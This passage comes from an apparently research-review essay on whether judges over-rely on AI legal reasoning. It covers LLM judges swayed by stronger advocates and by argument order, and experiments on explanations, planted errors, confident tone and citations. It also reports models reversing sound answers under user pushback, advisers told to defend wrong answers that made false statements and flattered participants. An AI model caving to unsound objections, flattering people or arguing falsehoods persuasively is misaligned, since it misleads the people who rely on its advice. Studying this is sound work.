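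Because the advocates argued both sides of every case at random, a judge that ignored their arguments would let each of them win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis therefore measured persuadability as the distance from 50%. For two advocates that win m₁ and m₂ of n contests against each other, the formula is:

persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 contests and the other wins 25, the result is 0.25. If each wins 50, the result is zero.

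Every judge model could be persuaded to some degree. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on the judge model. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time. Scottish Legal News' *Study* (2026) reports that the researchers are concerned AI decision-makers could favour parties with better lawyers or better AI tools.

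A low score on this measure is not always good. GPT-5-nano, a small model, was among the hardest to persuade when run on its minimal reasoning setting. But it changed its answer 58% of the time when Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the two sides, so it seems to have been unable to tell the arguments apart. The steadiest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed its answer 11% of the time, and some of those changes were probably random.

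Sound legal content explained part of the persuasion. In all eight direct contests, an advocate model that had seen the arguments from the real case beat the same model without them, though usually by a small margin. Suttle and Lillis could not say how much of the remaining effect came from style.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on its higher reasoning setting, reversed its original answer in 11% of cases when it received only an argument for the other side, and in 55% when the same argument came as a user's reply to its first answer. GPT-5.1 showed no such pattern. A judge who tests a memo by objecting to it could therefore get some models to agree even when the objection is unsound.

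Human judges also respond to good advocates, and Suttle and Lillis did not test human judges, so their study cannot show that models are more easily swayed. Newer models have replaced the ones they used, and the larger models in the study were generally harder to sway. The difference from risk scores remains, however. A judge who reads only the model's analysis may not realise that a better brief, or the same two briefs in the opposite order, would have produced a different analysis.

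### Accuracy against events and against the law

Researchers usually report the accuracy of pretrial tools as an AUC ("area under the curve"). The AUC is the probability that a tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen released defendant who was later arrested than to a randomly chosen one who was not, with ties counting as half. The range of 0.64 to 0.73 for pretrial tools means they rank such a pair correctly roughly two times in three. For sentencing tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a range of 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people.

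Researchers prefer the AUC to the share of correct predictions because reoffending may be rare. If fewer than 5% of defendants reoffend, a tool that predicts that nobody will is right more than 95% of the time but useless to a judge. The AUC shows how well a tool ranks people by risk. It doesn't show whether one in ten people with a stated risk of 10% reoffend, and few studies check that.

The figures for legal reasoning look much better. *Silicon Formalism* repeated an experiment in which 61 US federal judges had 50 minutes to decide the car accident case. In some versions the judge sat in Wyoming, which has a firm rule of applying the law of the state where the accident happened. In others the judge sat in South Dakota, which uses the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The designers took that to mean the state where both people lived. They also varied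 where the accident happened and which party deserved more sympathy.

The human judges gave the answer the designers counted as correct 52% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each gave it in all 200 runs. Four other models scored between 75% and 92%, and two older ones scored 50%.

These percentages can't be compared directly with the AUCs. An AUC measures how well a tool's ranking matches what people went on to do. Posner and Saran compared a model's answer with one that the designers had chosen in advance, and they doubt that the judges who chose differently were always wrong. Posner and Saran think South Dakota's standard, which lists several considerations, including where the injury occurred, allows more than one answer. The judges applied the Kansas cap in 31% of cases, while the designers' answers required it in 46%. Some judges may have thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman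 most of her compensation.

That defence works less well for Wyoming, where the rule is firm. When the accident happened in Kansas and the plaintiff was the more sympathetic party, only about a third of the judges applied Kansas law, as the rule required. But each version had an average of only about eight judges, and the judges worked without clerks or colleagues.

The earlier *Judge AI* experiment has a similar problem. It compared GPT-4o with 31 federal judges on a war crimes appeal. When precedent favoured upholding the conviction of a sympathetic defendant, GPT-4o upheld it every time, while the judges did so 40% of the time. But the precedent was persuasive, not binding, so the judges were free to reject it.

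Rearrest is an imperfect measure of crime, since the police miss some offenders and arrest some innocent people, but researchers who check the same database will agree on whether an arrest took place. Lawyers may read the same case and disagree about the answer, and about whether a good judge should ever depart from a rule to avoid an injustice. A ruling can be reviewed on appeal, but many cases never get that far. Appeal judges also disagree with each other, which is why Suttle and Lillis chose split appeals.

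### When following the AI more often is an improvement

Suppose a judge working alone decides 80 cases in 100 correctly and an AI decides 95 correctly. If the judge always follows the AI, the judge will make five errors instead of 20. All five will count as overreliance, an error the unaided judge never made. A study that counted only overreliance would make the AI look harmful.

Fok and Weld distinguish two ways of grading reliance. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the person follows the AI when it turns out to be right and rejects it when it turns out to be wrong. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the person follows the AI whenever it can be expected to do better than they would. Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance because people can't know how a decision will turn out when they make it. For example, choosing the best available doctor is sensible even if the treatment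 later fails.

By this standard, the Dane County judge may have been right to resist the PSA, whose recommendations misclassified more defendants than the judge did. The judges in the field studies may have been responding to the quality of the advice rather than its format. If so, their modest use of risk scores is weak evidence of how they would treat a more accurate adviser.

A judge needs to know how accurate the AI is on the type of question at hand, because an average can mislead. GPT-4.1 got 50% in the car accident experiment by always picking the state where both people lived. It was right in every South Dakota version and wrong in every Wyoming version, so following it would have helped only a South Dakota judge. GPT-5's perfect score also came from a single legal problem, with all the relevant materials supplied, so it does not show how the model would do on a case where it had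 to find the law itself.

### Why lawyers may handle arguments better than numbers

There is a good case that written reasoning will influence judges less than risk scores do, and perhaps mislead them less, although much of the theory above suggests the opposite. Lawyers spend years learning to find the weak step in an argument, and judges do it every working day while two sides try to persuade them. Few have comparable training in statistics. A judge reading a memo can check whether the cited case really stands for the proposition and whether its facts differ, but a score of 3 gives the judge little to test.

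Two of the theories suggest that judges may be better at evaluating a written legal argument than a risk score. In the elaboration likelihood model, expertise helps people judge an argument on its content. Fok and Weld point out that people can verify an answer only if they know enough about the task to recognise a good one. Judges know far more about legal argument than about predicting behaviour. The Polish examiners who marked the AI-written rulings found the flaws once they read carefully.

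People with legal training can still disagree about the quality of an argument. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates to compare pairs of arguments for the same side and pick the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, barely more than expected by chance. Both graduates and the AI judges rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate. The AI judges consistently ranked GPT-4o last, but neither graduate did. The test has limited bearing on judges because the graduates were much less experienced and were predicting persuasiveness, not looking for errors.

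Lawyers' advantage probably depends on whether the error appears in the text. A trained reader can find a misquoted statute or a step that does not follow, but can't tell from the text alone which comments Ho and Martin's agent may have missed. If the optimistic prediction is right, judges with enough time should catch more visible errors when they read a written analysis than when they see only an answer, but they should not catch more omissions.

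## Experiments that add a written explanation to AI advice

Researchers test what an explanation adds by giving two groups of people the same AI advice and showing an explanation to only one group. The best-known result is that explanations make people more likely to follow the advice whether or not it is correct. If this held for judges, they would accept more of an AI's correct answers, and more of its incorrect ones, when the answers came with written reasoning. The evidence is fairly consistent that explanations lead people to accept more correct advice, but mixed on whether they also lead people to accept more incorrect advice. In one recent experiment with logic questions, people who read explanations corrected more of the AI's errors.

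### Where the claim comes from

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed earlier experiments that had found explanations helpful, and saw that the AI was more accurate than the people it advised, often by a wide margin. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI's help, while the AI alone managed 87%. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their scores, even if it doesn't help them notice its mistakes.

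The team therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants were crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative. Others answered logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Everyone who had AI help saw its answer and a percentage for its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For the LSAT, participants read short arguments written by people, because the team found no software that could produce reasonable ones.

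Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, for example, people scored 89% with the confidence figure alone and 88% when an explanation of the AI's answer was added. But on beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Later papers often cite this result as evidence that explanations persuade people without informing them.

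The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw an explanation of its answer did 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on this task were easy to spot, since most people working alone got those reviews right. Participants also learned after each review whether their answer had been correct, so they could discover that the AI was unreliable. One wrote that they gave up on its advice after two wrong answers.

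Few people used the LSAT explanations to check the AI's answer. In a sample of participants' comments, 2% of those who mentioned explanations on the LSAT had used them this way, compared with 17% on the review tasks. Testing an argument about a logic question takes more work than seeing that the AI has highlighted the wrong phrase in a review.

The team also tried showing people the argument for the AI's second choice when its confidence was low. As intended, people agreed with the AI's low-confidence answers less often, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. To be more accurate, they also had to find the right answer.

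### Paragraphs, sources and contradictions

Language models now supply a written explanation with almost any answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested how these explanations affected 308 people who answered obscure factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each person saw eight answers from a fictitious model called Theta, half of them wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

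| What came with the answer | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Explanations raised agreement with both correct and wrong answers, as the claim predicts. The rise was larger for correct answers, but Kim and colleagues did not report a significant difference between the two effects. Agreement with wrong answers also had less room to rise, because the team had deliberately picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong. The false answer therefore often sounded more plausible than the true one even without an explanation.

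Sources, unlike explanations, both raised agreement with correct answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37% of the time if they opened a source and 24% of the time if they didn't. Those who clicked may already have been more careful people. Even after opening a source, participants got nearly two-thirds of these questions wrong, although the sources were real and mostly accurate.

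Three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction. In the Brazil example, Theta answered yes, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, or roughly half. People agreed with the three contradictory answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. Kim and colleagues had not planted the contradictions, and the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. Most people still accepted the contradictory answers, but the lower rate suggests that some readers notice a visible flaw.

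An explanation can also take the place of the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim, such as one about the energy that windmills produce, or to do more research. Everyone saw the AI's certainty as a percentage and could click to open the two documents behind its verdict. One group got nothing more, another also got a written explanation of the verdict, and a third got a written explanation of the AI's uncertainty.

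When people saw only the percentage, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who also saw a written explanation. Yet the explanations did not significantly change how often people used the AI's verdict. People accepted wrong verdicts 35.5% of the time with the percentage alone, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict and 32.1% with an explanation of the uncertainty. Reading less of the evidence did no measurable harm here, perhaps because most people still opened at least one document. A judge who reads a memo instead of the record takes a bigger risk, since the memo may leave something out.

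### Explanations for predictions

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) used tasks that resemble risk scoring. The 320 participants predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether an adult earned more than $108,000 a year. They worked from a short table of facts, such as absences and hours of study for the students, or occupation and education for the adults. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied predictions that were right about 70% of the time. Each participant decided 20 cases and learned the correct answer after each one.

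A quarter of the participants saw the prediction alone. The rest also saw one of three kinds of explanation. For the neutral kind, the researchers simply asked the model for its reasons. They asked for "a persuasive style" for the second kind and "a propaganda and logical fallacies style" for the most extreme. The explanations were of broadly similar length. One of the extreme explanations described a 28-year-old manager as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph".

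People followed the AI significantly more often than they did with the AI's prediction alone only when the explanation was neutral. The increase for mildly persuasive explanations was close to significant, and extremely persuasive ones did not raise reliance further. Accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups, nor did the match between people's confidence and their accuracy. These results did not support the team's predictions, made before the experiment, that more persuasive text would lead people to follow the AI more often and make them less accurate.

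The extreme prompt asked for bad reasoning as well as strong language, and people may have been reacting to either, so the result does not establish that readers resist hard selling. People also took much longer to respond to these texts, perhaps because they were puzzled or were looking for the real reasons underneath. The experiment did not include any text comparable to a good legal brief, which is persuasive without obvious fallacies.

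The unchanged accuracy is surprising because relying more on a fairly accurate AI should have improved it. If an AI is right 70% of the time and people in a yes-or-no task follow it in ten more cases, regardless of whether it is right, they would gain about seven correct decisions and lose about three. Marusich and colleagues looked for the reason in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. People who saw no explanation were better at telling the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones.

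The manager in the income task worked only 28 hours a week, which should count against a high salary. All three versions of the explanation explained this away. The neutral one mentioned bonuses and stock options, the persuasive one proposed a high hourly wage, and the extreme one called the short hours "a strategic choice". Readers could not check any of these claims against the table. The theory that explanations help only when people can verify them predicts little benefit for such tasks, and the same would apply to a paragraph attached to a defendant's risk score.

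Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, reported a more favourable result. They asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. Three car experts determined the correct answers. When the advice was right, explanations raised the share of people who followed it from 69.9% to 74.6%. When it was wrong, the share who overrode it did not change significantly (40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them). By the formula for aided accuracy, people were right about 62% of the time without explanations and about 65% with them.

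Mishra and colleagues warn against concluding from this that explanations helped people separate good advice from bad, because the effect on following the AI did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice. People followed the AI more, and it was usually right. The margin of error for overriding is also wide, ranging from a fall of about eight percentage points to a rise of about four. Everyone would have done better to accept the AI's advice every time, which would have scored 75%.

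In the same experiment, some participants saw two further assessments from the same model, one based only on the car's photographs and one only on its specifications. When these two agreed, people overrode wrong advice 25.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% when they could not see the separate assessments. They seem to have taken the agreement as confirmation, but the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right just as often when the two assessments conflicted. Legal software could easily include a similar display, and a judge who asks a model for a second memo and gets the same answer could make the same mistake.

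### Probabilities against prose

Unlike the studies above, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared an explanation with a probability. It did so twice, once with visual puzzles and once with LSAT questions. The participants were university science and engineering students, who earned money for each correct answer.

A preliminary experiment with 27 students measured the effect of an AI's answer separately from that of its explanation. The students first solved a visual puzzle alone by choosing the panel that completed a pattern. They then saw the AI's answer, followed by an explanation, which was either a paragraph or a heatmap of the parts of the image that most influenced the AI's answer. They could change their own answer after each step. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer, but the explanation did not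 improve it further (48.8%). Confidence barely changed after the answer, then rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation.

Students were less likely to change their first answer if they were confident in it. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed 81.8% of their least confident answers to match it, compared with 35.9% of their most confident ones. This fits the suggestion that judges should form a provisional view before reading an AI's analysis, though doing so would protect confident mistakes as well as sound judgments.

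In the main puzzle experiment, 100 students in five groups of 20 each attempted ten puzzles. One group worked without AI and got 24.6% right. The other four groups saw AI answers, 60% of which were correct, and scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. What else they saw with the answers made no significant difference to their accuracy.

The results hint at the familiar pattern of explanations increasing agreement with the AI whether it is right or wrong. Students who read explanations agreed with 84.2% of the AI's correct answers but recovered from only 16.2% of its errors (13 of 80), the lowest recovery of any group. Students who saw a probability for each option agreed with 75.8% of correct answers and recovered from 37.5% of errors (30 of 80). The differences in recovery across the groups narrowly missed statistical significance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations, while a specialised image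 network produced the probabilities, so some of the gap could come from the particular mistakes each system made.

Explanations did far better on the LSAT questions. Eighty students, again in groups of 20, each answered ten questions with four options. ChatGPT-5 supplied the AI answers, six of which were correct.

| What came with the AI's answer | Agreement with correct answers | Error recovery | Accuracy |
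|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation written by people | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation written by the model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The formula for aided accuracy shows where the difference between prose and probabilities came from:

Model's explanation: (0.6 × 89.2%) + (0.4 × 47.5%) = 53.5% + 19.0% = 72.5%

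Probabilities: (0.6 × 55.0%) + (0.4 × 35.0%) = 33.0% + 14.0% = 47.0%

Of the 25.5-point advantage, 20.5 points came from accepting more correct answers and 5 points from correcting more errors. Students given probabilities rejected nearly half of the AI's correct answers. They would have scored 60% by copying every answer, and only the group with the model's explanations scored higher than that.

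The model's explanations made students more likely to agree with the AI's correct answers and to correct its errors. This is the clearest evidence against the claim that explanations increase reliance on AI whether or not it is right. Students who read the explanations still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

The recovery result is less certain than the accuracy result. The number of recoveries rose from 22 out of 80 with the AI's answer alone to 38 out of 80 with the model's explanations, but each group had only 20 students. Cohen and colleagues report that recovery differed significantly across the four groups, but they give the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, so one may be a copying error. They report comparisons between individual groups for accuracy but not for recovery.

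Recovery and overreliance could both rise, because each question had more than one wrong option. Suppose that without an explanation, 45% of students choose the AI's wrong answer, 27.5% choose a different wrong answer and 27.5% choose the right one. With an explanation, those shares might become 50%, 2.5% and 47.5%. Recovery would then have risen by 20 points and overreliance by five. The recovery rates in this example are real and the overreliance rates are invented, but the published percentages do not rule this out.

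### How the wrong LSAT answers came about

How an explanation of a wrong answer was produced may affect how easily readers notice the error. In the LSAT experiment, the wrong answers were ChatGPT-5's own mistakes. According to the appendix, the team ran difficult questions through the model in advance and chose ten, four of which it had answered incorrectly. Students then read its unedited text. In the experiment with the fictitious Theta, the researchers told ChatGPT which answer to defend, including the wrong ones. A model's ordinary mistakes are closer to what a judge would meet in practice, and the explanations for them may contain more visible weaknesses.

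The prompt matters even more. ChatGPT-5 was instructed to describe each of the four options, and how it related to the question, in one or two sentences. A student who doubted the AI's choice could therefore also read about the correct answer. The text is more like a memo that discusses each side's position than a draft ruling that argues for one. Fok and Weld's account of verifiability favours this kind of comparison, so the high recovery rate may not apply to one-sided text.

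A plain restatement of each option may also have helped by making the questions easier to understand. The researchers recruited students through university mailing lists and paid them in Israeli shekels, so English was probably a second language for many of them. The researchers required sufficient English but did not test it. A judge who reads legal English every day would benefit much less from such a restatement.

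The human-written explanations came from the earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Those for the correct options were taken from a commercial LSAT guide. The guide had none for the wrong options, so one of the researchers wrote arguments in the same tone to make those options sound right. Comparing the human-written explanations with the machine-written ones therefore does not show that machines explain better than experts.

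The probabilities were unreliable. ChatGPT-5 stated them itself in response to the same prompt, and it often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. A judge's risk score has a firmer basis because its developers can compare its predictions with what happened to real defendants. The LSAT result therefore shows that a helpful paragraph worked better than an unreliable number, but it is little evidence of how the paragraph would compare with a reliable number.

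The AI's probabilities were more spread out on the visual puzzles, and the students did not fully use this as a warning. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the students would have been if they had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability was more than ten points above the next, and otherwise kept their own. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with the 60.5% they achieved. This is only a calculation on their existing answers, but it suggests that people can see a useful number and still not get its full benefit.

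### How far the claim holds

Explanations usually made people more willing to accept correct advice, but their effect on error recovery varied, and so did the net effect. If an explanation raises agreement with correct advice by G points and lowers error recovery by L points, it improves accuracy whenever the AI is right more often than L / (G + L). For Theta's explanations without sources, G was 11.0 and L was 4.6, so they would improve accuracy with any AI that was right more than about 29% of the time. For the used cars, the threshold is about 33%. Both are much lower than the two-in-three threshold in the invented example at the start, though they assume that agreement and recovery stay the same as the AI's accuracy changes. On the LSAT, the model's explanations improved both rates, so there was no such threshold.

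For a court, higher overall accuracy will not make up for the additional mistakes if they fall mainly on one type of case or one group of defendants.

The type of task alone does not explain the different results, since Bansal and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues both used LSAT questions. In the earlier experiment, explanations written by people lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong. In the later one, recovery was slightly higher with explanations from the same collection than with the answer alone, at 29 out of 80 compared with 22. The earlier participants were crowdworkers who also saw the AI's confidence, while the later ones were students who did not. The questions and the AI also differed, so nobody can say which difference mattered. Cohen and colleagues make the same point about their own puzzles and LSAT questions, which differed in the model, the style of explanation and the quality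 of the probabilities as well as in the task.

Reviews of many experiments are also mixed. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people with AI help did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, found that AI help improved people's performance more when the AI gave an explanation. But it compared different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had better AIs or easier tasks. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis in which people given explanations often did no better than people given only the AI's prediction.

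*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the experiments in the 2024 review and singled out explanations combined with feedback on outcomes as a promising way to improve joint performance. The book reviewers who learned to ignore a faulty AI got such feedback after every decision. But the people who predicted incomes and grades got it too, and explanations did not make them more accurate. Judges rarely get comparable feedback, since most rulings are never appealed and an appeal may take months.

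None of the participants in these experiments was a judge deciding a case. *AutoAnalysis* found that crowdworkers gained less from AI than other people did, which is a reason to expect better results from professionals. Judges are also trained to test arguments and may have to justify their decisions in writing. But the participants read a few sentences or a paragraph about a question that often took them about a minute, while a judge may receive ten pages on a dispute with hundreds of pages of evidence. Written reasoning will probably lead judges to accept more of an AI's correct answers. Whether they will also accept more of its errors probably depends on whether they can check the reasoning with the time and materials they have.

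## Experiments that vary the fluency and soundness of the reasoning

An experiment that compares advice with and without an explanation cannot show whether readers responded to the argument itself or only to its length and confident tone. To separate these effects, researchers have planted errors in otherwise sound reasoning, changed its tone or length, and had AI advisers argue for wrong answers. Written reasoning should help judges catch an AI's mistakes if they respond mainly to how sound it is, but if tone and length matter more, a confident memo with a wrong conclusion could persuade them almost as well as a correct one.

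### Planted errors

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 online workers one social situation each, in a picture and a short text. They also saw a language model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, with its step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning was sound in some versions, but in others the researchers had removed a step, added a contradiction or inserted an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments.

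People reported an error in 69.0% of the versions with a contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail, and only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the sound versions. Subtracting this false-alarm rate leaves about 24 percentage points for missing steps and more than 50 for each of the other two errors. Readers outside an experiment may notice even fewer errors, since nobody asks them to look for one.

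People who missed an error agreed with the verdict almost as strongly (4.08) as those who had read sound reasoning (4.21), while people who noticed one agreed less (3.30). Noticing the error may have lowered their agreement, but people who already disliked the verdict may also have searched harder for a flaw.

These results fit the prediction that readers catch errors in the text more easily than omissions. The omissions here were also fairly easy to catch, because a careful reader could work out from the argument that a step was missing. That reader could not work out from an argument that a model's search had missed a case.

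Omissions were the most common error when Park and colleagues examined the unedited reasoning of six models. A court could ask a second model to look for omissions, but the results depend on the prompt. AI checkers found 31% of the omissions when asked a general question about errors. A prompt that described the three types of error raised this to 79% without increasing false alarms. A prompt aimed at omissions raised it to 90%, but the checkers also flagged half of the sound versions.

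### Tone, length and citations

The same experiment varied how certain the reasoning sounded, using hedges such as "might" and "perhaps" or confident phrases such as "without doubt". People reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged versions, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Confident wording seems to have made them less critical of the reasoning. Their agreement with the verdict and their trust hardly changed.

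The effect on real errors may be smaller than the drop in these rates. The three rates average 46%, well below the 58% average for the three kinds of flawed reasoning, so they appear to include the sound versions. Part of the drop could be a fall in false alarms. But the effect was largest for omissions, which were already the hardest errors to notice.

The length of an explanation also affects how much readers trust an answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was correct. In one set of experiments, 179 people saw answers with a long explanation, a short one or none, worded to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure. The long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words long, depending on the model. People were more confident in answers with a short explanation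 than in those with none, and most confident in answers with a long one.

Long explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Their confidence ratings had an AUC of 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, barely better than guessing. The models' internal probabilities for their answers were more informative, with an AUC of about 0.75 or higher. The software could have shown readers these probabilities but did not.

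Wording could supply some of that signal. People's confidence depended strongly on phrases such as "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal probability, people were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers did not become more accurate, probably because few of them knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. A judge would often know enough to do so. The models in these experiments are several generations old, so the size of the gap may have changed.

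Citations can work as a surface cue too. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 303 people asked ChatGPT their own questions and rated how much they trusted the answers. Some answers came with one or five links. For some participants the links were relevant, and for others the researchers took them at random from earlier participants' questions. Even random links raised trust, though relevant links raised it more. Five links raised trust no more than one did. Participants checked the links for fewer than 10% of the answers that had any, and they reported less trust in the answers they checked.

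### Answers that readers cannot verify

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied how people judge an AI's answers to questions they can't solve themselves. The participants were high-school graduates, and the questions came from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. Of the five groups of 25 people, one saw only the AI's answers. Each of the other four also saw either the raw reasoning the model produced before answering, a summary of that reasoning, an explanation that defended the answer, or arguments for and against it.

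False trust is the share of the answers a person accepts that are in fact wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Explanation defending the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
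| Raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' figures, false trust was highest when people saw the answer alone, although they write that raw reasoning and one-sided explanations increased it. One-sided explanations led people to accept slightly more wrong answers, but they increased acceptance of right answers much more, so a smaller share of the accepted answers were wrong.

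False trust also depends on how often the AI is right, and in this experiment it was right half of the time. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people accepted its right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, false trust would be about 8% with the one-sided explanation and 9% with the answer alone. A court that wants to know whether explanations mislead judges needs the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers as well as the false-trust figure.

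Arguments for and against gave the best result, and only the group that saw them accepted clearly more right answers and clearly fewer wrong ones than the group that saw the answer alone. However, each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily produce a gap of seven points. People who said they already knew how to solve a problem were right 80.0% of the time with the answer alone and 61.5% with arguments on both sides. Very few answers fell into this category, but the difference is a reason not to assume that experts would benefit in the same way.

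People were poor judges of what helped them. They rated the one-sided explanation as helpful most often (83.0%). When they found the raw reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. This doesn't necessarily mean that poor reasoning made them more careful, because most of the answers that came with reasoning they found unhelpful were wrong.

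### Advisers that argue for a wrong answer

In the experiments so far, readers could not question the AI. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, allowed this in four experiments with preregistered hypotheses. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the adviser which answer to defend. Depending on the group, the adviser defended the right answer in all, half or none of the first four discussions. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer. The main measure was how often participants switched to the adviser's answer.

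The third experiment is the most useful for comparing written reasoning with risk scores. For the fifth discussion, the researchers gave each of the 420 students the question that student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so any change of answer was a mistake. Some students talked with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, while others saw a one-line hint that named an answer without giving reasons. Only some students learned the correct answer after each question.

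| Feedback and the adviser's record | Switched after a conversation | Switched after a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback, adviser always right before | 67% | 25% |
| Feedback, adviser always wrong before | 21% | 6% |
| No feedback, adviser always right before | 38% | 19% |
| No feedback, adviser always wrong before | 48% | 16% |

Overall, 42% of students gave up a correct answer they had been sure of after a conversation, compared with 17% after a hint. This suggests that an argument can mislead people far more than a bare answer. The comparison with courts is loose, because a hint states a definite answer while a risk score gives a likelihood, and an adviser in a conversation can respond to objections, unlike a finished memo.

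Students learned to discount a bad adviser only if they received feedback. Without it, the difference between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant. Even feedback was not always enough. In the first experiment, an AI that had just been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of people on a fifth question they had felt unsure about, although they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, the figure was 89%.

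Judges sometimes get feedback on risk scores, when someone they released misses court, but they rarely get feedback on legal analysis. If feedback is partly why judges discount risk scores, they may be slower to discount a model that gives bad legal advice.

The evidence on whether true claims persuade better than false ones is mixed. In the first two experiments, the AI was no more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong on the fifth question, where people had little confidence in their own answers. In the fourth, which used GPT-5 and questions that people felt sure about, the AI succeeded 78% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Human advisers succeeded 65% of the time when they were right and 33% when they were wrong, a larger and statistically significant difference.

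Jones and colleagues then combined the first and last discussions from all four experiments, leaving out those where the truth of the claim depended on the adviser's record. The AI persuaded people 81% of the time when its claim was true and 71% when it was false. This advantage for true claims grew with people's initial confidence, from about one percentage point at 50% confidence to about 17 points at 90%, mainly because people who were confident and correct were hard to mislead. With hints, true claims had no advantage. A conversation therefore persuades more than a bare answer, but it also gives people with firm knowledge a chance to recognise a bad argument.

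The advisers' manner may also have mattered. Those who flattered the participant in their first message were more likely to succeed, after the researchers allowed for what the participant had said first. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not assign advisers to flatter. Participants who enjoy thinking hard were harder to persuade, but those who described themselves as more expert in a subject were not. That second result is weak evidence about judges, because few participants claimed advanced knowledge.

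The AI's task was also unusual because, unlike an ordinary legal tool, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 had instructions to defend a wrong answer in some discussions. The models made false statements in 94% of those discussions. The participants had little reason to resist, as they earned nothing extra for being right.

### What a number leaves out

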